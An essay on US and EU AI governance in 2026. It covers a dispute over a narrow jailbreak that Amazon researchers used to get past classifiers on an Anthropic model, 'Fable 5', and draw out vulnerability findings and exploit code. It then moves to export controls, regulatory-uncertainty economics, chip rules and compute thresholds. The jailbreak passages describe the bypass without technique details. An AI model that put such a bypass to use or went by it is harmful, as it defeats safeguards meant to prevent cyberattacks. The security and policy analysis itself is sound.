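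Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) explains that security teams often use such demonstrations to understand and repair their software. The output alone therefore does not show whether the user is an attacker or a defender.

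Anthropic ran the same problems through other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may get past the outer edge of the safeguards without reaching anything dangerous. The company says it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and that Amazon's technique reached only into the margin. By this account, the researchers did get past a safeguard, but only one that was blocking routine defensive work.

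Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report, since the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Her opinion is useful because she is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and she signed the open letter against the controls.

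The comparison with weaker models does not fully answer the government's case, because Amazon's demonstration showed only the minimum that the technique could extract from Fable 5. A more determined team might have extracted more than the published examples that other models could match, just as better elicitation can raise a test score. Anthropic's tests are the only public evidence that nothing worse lay behind the safeguard Amazon bypassed.

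On the other hand, the existence of a jailbreak was weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, because almost every model can be jailbroken. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, and it believes that every developer's safeguards have them. The important questions were how much the technique unlocked and whether it worked for other tasks. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

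Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards that officials had considered inadequate on June 12. It is unclear how much the testers contributed to the original decision. Ball writes that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared.

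### The administration's account

Sacks made the government's case most fully in public on June 13. He said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the full abilities of Mythos, according to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and would gladly lift it once the company fixed the problem.

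There is a reasonable argument for this account. Anthropic had told the public that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and it gave the safeguards as its reason for releasing Fable 5 anyway. An official who believed the company about Mythos had good reason to worry about any weakness in those safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access.

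Officials may also have been concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Outsiders had accessed the restricted model once before, in April, using information from a data breach. But the report did not identify the group or explain how it gained access, and Sacks based his public case on the jailbreak.

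The two sides' accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Officials describe hours of discussion before the letter, while the source at Anthropic describes a sudden demand with no explanation. But in its June 12 statement, Anthropic acknowledged that the government had given it "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, so the company knew roughly what the complaint was, even if nobody had put it in writing.

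| Claim | Who makes it | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| The US government issued the directive | Anthropic | A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent it |
| The government gave 90 minutes' notice and no explanation | A source at Anthropic | Officials describe hours of talks that day |
| Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks | Anthropic said publicly that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall |
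| Weaker models produced the same results | Anthropic | Moussouris also considered the results ordinary defensive work |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases | Anthropic | Lutnick said the government had analyzed and approved Fable 5 |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | An unnamed source | Anthropic says officials never raised this in talks about the jailbreak |

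Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) is the source for the confirmation in the first row. The public accounts of the 90-minute demand, the test results from other models, the 99 percent figure and CAISI's praise come only from the company, and those of the refusal and the suspected Chinese access come only from Sacks and other people close to the government.

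### Mistake, precaution or feud

Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws, but the controls lasted another 18 days. Officials either did not believe this comparison or were more worried about the bypass itself than about what it had produced so far. If they had simply misread the Amazon report, they could have lifted the controls as soon as Anthropic explained the mistake.

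Precaution explains the delay better, since the government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had built the new classifier and promised closer cooperation. But it does not fully explain the order's design. A ban on foreign nationals alone would not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners were already using with few safeguards, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. The suspicion about China would explain both features, and also why the government restored Mythos 5 to US organizations first. Haste would explain them too, if export controls were the quickest tool available.

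The value of the precaution is also doubtful. If weaker models can do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, blocking it in Fable 5 barely hinders attackers, while honest programmers have more of their requests refused. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) argues that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, so a ban can only delay the problem. A delay of some months might still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software, but the controls also took the best tool for that work away from them.

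Another possible explanation is the administration's feud with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk," which Anthropic is contesting in court. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motive. Sacks denied any connection between the feud and the restrictions. Another official said the company was singled out because no other model on the market exceeded the level of Mythos. That is debatable, because CSIS considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber similar to Mythos, although OpenAI had also limited it to selected users.

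The limits on GPT-5.6 are the best evidence against a purely political explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, but they do not rule out political influence. OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order that forced it to recall a product three days after release. Critics had also spent almost two weeks accusing officials of singling out Anthropic by the time those officials approached OpenAI.

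The most likely explanation is that officials overestimated the danger of a common kind of jailbreak because it affected a model they already feared, then kept the controls until they could point to a result from them. Their distrust of the company may well have made them slower to accept its reassurances. To test this explanation, outsiders would need to see the letter, the Amazon report and CAISI's results for the old safeguards.

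### Three proposed remedies

Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
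- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The June case shows how the scale could be used and what it lacks. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain. It might score high for ease of use, since Anthropic officials called it relatively simple. Someone must still decide how to combine these scores, and an easy jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should probably not count for much. The proposal also sets no total that would justify government action. Anthropic says only that it would start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. Companies that sell AI models are writing the first draft, and they have an interest in keeping that class small.

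Ball proposed that the government stop clearing models one at a time. He published his plan on June 26, when he was about to join OpenAI, and said it did not represent the company's views. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model released, and argued that officials without a standard will always say no. Developers earn back much of the cost of a model in its first few months, so every week of waiting is expensive.

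In Ball's plan, developers would publish safety frameworks, as some state laws already require, and private auditors would check whether they follow them. The government would license the auditors and could either require certification or reward certified developers with access to federal contracts or some protection from lawsuits. He prefers auditing whole companies because a threshold for individual models soon becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Developers also use powerful models internally before anyone reviews them, and future models may change from week to week, which would make it hard to say exactly what the government had cleared. He sees much the same approach in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

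Ball accepts that auditors would at first check developers only against rules the developers had written themselves. He argues that nobody yet knows what excellent safety rules look like, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn quickly. Under his plan, officials in June could have asked an informed outsider how serious the bypass was. They would still have needed a rule for when a newly discovered jailbreak justifies a recall, which an audit of a company's general conduct does not provide.

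The remaining proposal is for Congress to pass a law. In its statement of June 12, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Frazier and Rozenshtein had also concluded that stability would have to come from Congress, since the president could change policy after a phone call. Congress could settle who decides, what evidence they must give the company, how soon they must review a restriction and who hears an appeal. It could leave an agency to define the findings that start and end a restriction, so the law would not need a technical threshold. Congress is slow, but Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could, on its own, publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models have the same weakness.

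### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration chose voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon, which had raised the alarm in June, did not sign. The same day, the vice president described working with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

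The accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on deadlines with the six companies on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

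These commitments do not supply the criteria missing in June. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes a model acting on its own, but the Fable 5 dispute was about what a user could get a model to do. The companies will also set their own minimum standards. The auditors resemble those in Ball's plan, but the announced terms do not mention a government license or a certificate that a company could lose.

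The June 2 order comes closer to providing a criterion, because the NSA must decide which models count as covered. But the benchmarking process is classified, and it measures a model's capabilities, not how well its safeguards work. A model that crosses the threshold becomes eligible for voluntary testing, and neither the order nor the accord specifies when the government may recall it. If another company reports a jailbreak in 2027, the Commerce Department can again send a private letter, and the developer will again have to negotiate to learn what would lift the restriction.

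## What do frequent rule changes cost?

A developer that knows another such letter could arrive will plan for one, even if none is ever sent. The switching cost discussed earlier arises when a rule changes, but expecting a change is also costly, because firms put off decisions they would regret if the rule changed.

### The value of waiting

A company that has built a data center or designed a chip for one market cannot recover most of its money if a new rule makes the project unprofitable. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to make such an investment to a financial option. The company can invest now or wait, and if it invests now, it gives up the chance to see what happens first.

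Suppose a project costs 100. It will be worth 160 if the rules stay lax and 60 if they tighten. The odds are even, and the government will decide within a year. A company that invests now gets a project worth 110 on average, a gain of 10. A company that waits will invest only if the rules stay lax, so it gains 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average. At a discount rate of 10 percent, 30 next year is worth about 27 today, so the company should wait, even though investing now is profitable on average.

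Uncertainty about the rule causes the delay, not the rule's strictness. If the government settled on a middling rule that made the project worth exactly 110, the company would gain 10 by investing now and about 9 by waiting, so it would build at once.

The company also needs to be very confident that the rules will stay lax before it will build. If the probability of that is *q*, investing now gains 100*q* − 40 on average, while waiting gains 60*q*/1.1. Investing now is better only if *q* is above 88 percent. If the company had to choose between investing now and never investing, *q* would only need to be above 40 percent.

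These results hold only if waiting costs the company little. If a year's delay would cost it more than about 17 in lost profits, or let a rival take the market, it should invest now. The company also has to learn something by waiting. When a rule flips every few months and the project will last 20 years, the company learns little from another year of watching about the average conditions the project will face. By this logic, firms delay most when they expect one lasting decision soon.

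The company loses fairly little from the delay. If the government announced its decision today, the company's average gain would be 30, so a year of uncertainty costs it less than 3. The example leaves out customers who go without the product and suppliers who go without orders, and they may lose more than the company does.

### Safety spending can wait too

Now suppose the project is a safety system that costs a developer 100 to build. If the rule that requires it survives, the system is worth 160 to the developer because it avoids penalties and lost sales. If the government repeals the rule, the system is worth only 60, for the accidents it prevents. The numbers are the same as before, so the developer does best to wait. It might have complied promptly if it had believed the rule was permanent.

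Penalties can change this if they apply during the wait. In the example, a penalty of more than about 17 for a year's delay would make it cheaper to comply at once. But a regulator that expects to drop a rule has little reason to enforce it. The developer's calculation also leaves out the risk the public bears during the delay, which the safety system would have reduced.

### What studies of policy uncertainty found

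The best-known studies measure investment and hiring in general, so applying their findings to safety spending is an inference. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built a monthly index by counting articles in ten large US newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". They adjusted each paper's count for the number of articles it published, then averaged across papers. To check the index, they had students read 12,000 articles, and an index based on the students' judgments moved closely with the automated one.

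They then compared firms that depend on government purchases to different degrees. Between 2006 and 2012, the index rose by 135 percent. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, their estimates imply that a rise of this size lowers the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate. The estimates also imply a one-time drop of 4.6 percentage points in annual employment growth, which averaged 3.4 percent.

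Bad economic news could produce the same pattern. In a recession, for example, newspapers write more about uncertainty and firms cut back. Comparing firms within the same period removes the effect of anything that affects them all equally. Baker and colleagues also controlled for forecasts of government purchases, so an expected loss of government orders is unlikely to explain the result. Sales at the exposed firms did not fall significantly, which is more consistent with postponing investment than with losing customers.

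Baker and colleagues have weaker evidence for the whole economy. A rise in the index as large as the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 was followed by a drop of about 6 percent in investment and 1.1 percent in industrial production. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to the model, the estimated effect on production shrank by about a third, so part of the original estimate probably reflected general pessimism. They say their results are not necessarily causal.

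Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, tested the waiting explanation more directly and found that when policy uncertainty rose, investment fell more at firms whose investments were harder to reverse. Waiting would explain this difference, because a firm that can easily resell its machines gains little by waiting, while general bad news should discourage that firm too. On average, they estimated that investment rates fall by about 8.7 percent when policy uncertainty doubles, according to a CFA Institute summary (2016). However, industries whose equipment is hard to resell may also suffer more in recessions, which could produce the same pattern. Gulen and Ion also used the index that Baker and colleagues had built, so any flaw in it affects both studies.

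Neither study isolates the effect of one rule that keeps changing. Much of the uncertainty after 2008 concerned taxes and government spending. The closest evidence for AI comes from separate indexes that Baker and colleagues built for health care and financial regulation. Firms in both industries invested less when uncertainty about their own field rose.

### The wind tax credit

Wind power is a useful test because the policy stopped and restarted on known dates. Since 1992, the US government has given wind farm owners a tax credit for the electricity their farms generate in the first ten years. Congress always set an expiry date for the credit and often failed to renew it in time. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, the credit lapsed three times between 1999 and 2004, and Congress restored it retroactively some months later each time. Developers rushed to finish projects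 before each deadline, then built far less the following year.

The swing was especially large in 2012 and 2013. New turbine capacity fell 92 percent, from 13,131 megawatts in 2012 to 1,084 in 2013, according to the industry's trade group (Evwind, *U.S. Wind Energy Construction Booms After 92 Percent Drop in 2013*, 2014). The credit had lapsed only briefly at the start of 2013, but the trade group said uncertainty had nearly halted development, which then took much of the year to resume. By December, developers were rushing to meet the next deadline and had more than 12,000 megawatts under construction, a record.

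The 92 percent figure overstates the damage because some projects finished in 2012 would otherwise have opened in 2013. The average for the two years was about 7,100 megawatts a year, so much of the fall was a change in timing.

MasterResource (2014), a blog hostile to wind subsidies, called the industry's explanation overly simplistic. It cited record-low gas prices, flat demand for electricity and a federal program of cash grants, which had led developers to build so many projects early that few were left by the end of 2012. These factors would probably have reduced construction in 2013 even if the credit had been secure. But the grants began in 2009, and RMI, a clean-energy research organization, points to similar dips in 2000, 2002 and 2004. The best evidence that the lapses themselves mattered is that the dips repeatedly coincided with the credit's deadlines.

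Changes in timing can be costly too. A turbine factory can plan for 7,100 megawatts of demand every year much more easily than for 13,000 one year and 1,000 the next. The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) found that manufacturers in the wind supply chain generally cut staff or closed plants in 2013, which it attributed to both uncertain demand and growing global competition.

Restoring a policy late can also waste money. The credit expired again at the end of 2013, and Congress did not extend it until December 2014. The U.S. Energy Information Administration expected this retroactive extension to produce little construction beyond what developers had already planned.

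### Announcements that nobody believes

Wind developers rushed because they thought Congress might let the credit expire. If they had been certain of renewal, they could have ignored the deadline. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why people may reasonably ignore what a government announces.

In one of their examples, a government does not want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood protection there. People build anyway, because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. They are right, and the government ends up paying for levees to protect houses it did not want built. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best to announce today is no longer the best to follow when the time comes.

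An AI rule can fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that from January, developers may not sell a powerful model without a costly safeguard. If most developers are unprepared in December, enforcing the rule would take useful products away from millions of people, so officials will be tempted to postpone it. Developers who foresee this have less reason to prepare, and the fewer who prepare, the stronger the temptation. Promises to relax a rule have the same weakness. A developer will hesitate to pay for tests meant to end a restriction if it suspects that officials will keep the restriction whatever the results.

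Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better by committing to a rule than by choosing the best action each time. A government can still respond to evidence it foresees by writing the rule as an if-then commitment. Unforeseen evidence is harder to handle, because a firm commitment may prevent the government from responding, but leaving itself a way out gives people a reason to doubt the commitment.

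Juan Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, made a related complaint in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). He argued that an administration that answers each advance with heavier regulation has hardly any policy. Londono wants light regulation to continue, but his objection applies equally to a government that loosens its rules after every disappointing model. It is also too broad, because a government could respond to every major advance and still be predictable if it published its planned responses in advance.

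### US chip export rules since January 2025

US rules on exporting AI chips have changed direction several times in less than two years.

| Date | US decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Commerce Department issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 9, 2025 | The government requires a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 13, 2025 | The Commerce Department says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
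| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| By the end of 2025 | The government agrees to sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule restricts remote access to chips and sales to five more countries | Mostly tighter |

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and, as the law firm Steptoe notes, imposed the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. Companies that had waited to prepare saved the money that others had spent on a system that never took effect.

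The Commerce Department formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, 18 months after it was dropped. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that in the meantime it was unclear whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid.

A sudden rule change can cost a single company billions of dollars. Nvidia had designed its weaker H20 chip specifically to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). After the April decision, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

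Most of this loss came from a sudden restriction, and a permanent ban would have caused it too. The later reversal makes the loss look avoidable. On May 28, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company could neither sell nor repurpose the chips. Less than two months later, the government told Nvidia it could sell H20s to China again. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that this followed intense lobbying by Huang, and that the government then announced it would take 15 percent of the sales.

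US permission to sell chips to China did not restore Nvidia's market there. In July 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then China, which had warned its companies against buying US chips, was controlling the supply itself. The first deliveries came in August, under import licenses that China granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, but the company has since stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

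Nobody can say how much of the lost business is due to the reversals in US restrictions. Customers who have been cut off once have good reason to find another supplier, but China was already trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, and the restrictions would have encouraged that even if they had never changed.

The November rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere, though it exempts many US-owned customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports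 that the Commerce Department issued the rule without the usual advance notice and comment.

The rule also includes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Operators may therefore face legal risk over data centers they have already built. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the rule could change again.

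Few of these decisions were responses to evidence about AI capabilities. A new administration, lobbying and concern about where chips end up explain them better. The case therefore shows the harm reversals can do, but offers little evidence of how often new findings about capabilities would justify one. The changes were also less random than they look in the table. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls since October 2022, despite the "fits and starts". A company that planned for that trend would have been less exposed to the reversals than one that relied on each new announcement.

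### Why AI investment kept rising

Unstable rules do not appear to have discouraged investment in the AI industry. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the later figure, 110 percent more than a year before, Nvidia reported. Most of that money is other companies' capital spending on AI, so it is a reasonable proxy for total capital spending on AI. On November 17, the day after the Commerce Department announced its new chip rule, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70 percent to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

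This is strong evidence against the idea that frequent rule changes stop AI investment. But it fits the theory of waiting if companies expect their projects to be profitable under any likely rule. Suppose the project that costs 100 would be worth 400 under lax rules and 150 under strict ones. Investing now gains 175 on average, and waiting a year gains only 159. The company would invest under either set of rules, so waiting only delays its profit. Competition makes waiting even less attractive, because a developer that pauses for a year may fall behind its rivals.

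The boom also does not show that frequent rule changes did no harm, because spending might have been higher under steadier rules. An effect as large as the one Gulen and Ion estimated, about 9 percent, would be easy to miss in sales that more than doubled in a year. Losses in the part of the business most exposed to the rules are also hard to see in the total. H20 sales to China made up about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though they stopped partway through. By the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of revenue.

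Chip sales also don't measure what developers spent on safety. A data center can be profitable under strict or lax rules, but a safeguard that a developer would build only because the law requires it loses much of its value to the developer if the law is repealed. Unstable rules could therefore delay safeguards while barely slowing the race to build more capable models.

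## What does it cost to keep a rule after the evidence has moved?

A government that leaves its AI rules alone can avoid the problems that come with reversing them, but AI keeps changing. Rules and decisions not to act cause problems too once they are outdated. Compute thresholds are an example of how quickly a reasonable rule can become outdated.

### Why lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

When lawmakers set these thresholds, training computation was a fairly good guide to what a model could do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" behind this. As developers trained models with more computation and data, the models' prediction errors fell at a predictable rate, so a regulator could estimate roughly how capable a model would be before anyone built it. Large training runs also needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could track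 those runs and leave small companies and ordinary users alone.

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. Training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission. Estimates collected in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.5 at 5 × 10^25, both above the threshold. Claude 2 and the larger Llama 3 model fell below it, at 3.9 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24.

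President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about four and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The requirement probably covered no existing model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, explains that a threshold above the current frontier covers models whose abilities are hard to predict, while one at the frontier covers models that may already be dangerous. A lower threshold is more cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

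Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 arbitrary, and Caputo notes that the Commerce Secretary was supposed to replace it with a better definition. President Trump revoked the order, but California and New York then put the same figure into state statutes, which are harder to change than an executive order.

### How computation became a worse guide

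Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace has continued, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in June 2024, when the EU finished its law, would need about 7 × 10^23 in December 2026, or one-thirteenth as much. The estimate is rough, and at the ends of its confidence interval the reduction would be about fourfold or 64-fold.

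A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model keeps much of the large one's ability, so its own training computation is a poor guide to what it can do, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would stay below the EU's threshold after 1 percent more computation, however much its abilities changed.

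The biggest gap concerns inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one mentions it. In the paper's illustrative example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Those figures aren't measurements, but extra computation during inference can add a lot of ability, as it has in reasoning models such as o3.

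*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference computation. This would track ability better but would be harder to use in law, because someone would have to choose the weights and customers can decide after release how much computation to use on each question.

All of this makes 10^25 too high to catch some capable models, but the technology industry considers it too low. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the EU had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026. The two criticisms rest on different views of what the threshold is for. The Commission says it is meant to single out the most advanced models, in which case it should rise as leading developers train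 larger ones. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should instead fall as training gets cheaper.

The Commission can limit the damage by designating a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Caputo doubts this will be enough. He argues that it works while a few well-known companies build all the leading models, but not if cheaper methods let many more companies build them.

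### What defenders of compute thresholds reply

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of these thresholds mostly concede that computation is a poor measure of danger, but they think the alternatives are worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but that people often discover capabilities only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen or misused the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that computation is objective and lets regulators intervene early.

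In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the defense depend on what the threshold triggers. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. If a threshold only requires developers to register a model, setting it badly makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. If it restricts deployment, the same mistake has much worse consequences, and regulators need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria they can adapt.

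This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it helps much less when they miss small but dangerous ones. A registry that leaves those models out may reassure officials who should be worried. A compute threshold is therefore easiest to defend as a first filter, with some other way to reach the models it misses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, also recommends regular reviews.

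### Europe's deadlines and missing standards

Lawmakers also set the dates in a law long before they know whether anyone will be ready, and the EU and Colorado both had to move dates in their AI laws.

| Duties | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| EU: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
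| Colorado: AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing | February 2026 | January 1, 2027, under a narrower law |

Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. The Commission asked European standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Many member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

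The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), its official text, states that keeping the original date could have significantly increased costs. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline.

The delay will weaken oversight even after it ends, because the AI Act generally does not cover high-risk systems that companies put on the market before its duties begin, unless they later change the design significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that hiring software launched before December 2027 may stay outside it indefinitely. Under the final text, a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling others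 of the same model. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that this rewards companies for launching their riskiest products early. Companies revise most software often, so the number of exempt systems will depend on which updates regulators count as significant.

Critics attribute the postponement to lobbying. Technology companies had spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, according to Verdict (2025), and 46 chief executives had signed a letter to the EU. The US government had also pressed Brussels over its AI rules. Soares cites a finding that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent were with nongovernmental organizations. The spending and meeting figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence.

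The lack of standards was a real problem, however, and the government would have had to respond to it even without lobbying. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, so a delay of a few months would not have been enough. Lobbying more plausibly explains why lawmakers did not require products launched during the delay to comply later, which they could have done while still moving the dates.

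The EU had new evidence about its own readiness, but none that high-risk AI had become safer. When it did respond to new evidence about AI, it tightened the law. The Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, citing how widely people now use such tools.

The Commission first proposed keeping the power to move the dates again, depending on how ready the standards and authorities were. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, from a civil-society project on digital policy, objected that this left businesses without a firm date. Lawmakers fixed the dates instead. Companies can now plan, but the EU will face the same problem in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

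### Colorado's law that never took effect

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly because he shared the technology industry's fear that it would hold back innovation, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025).

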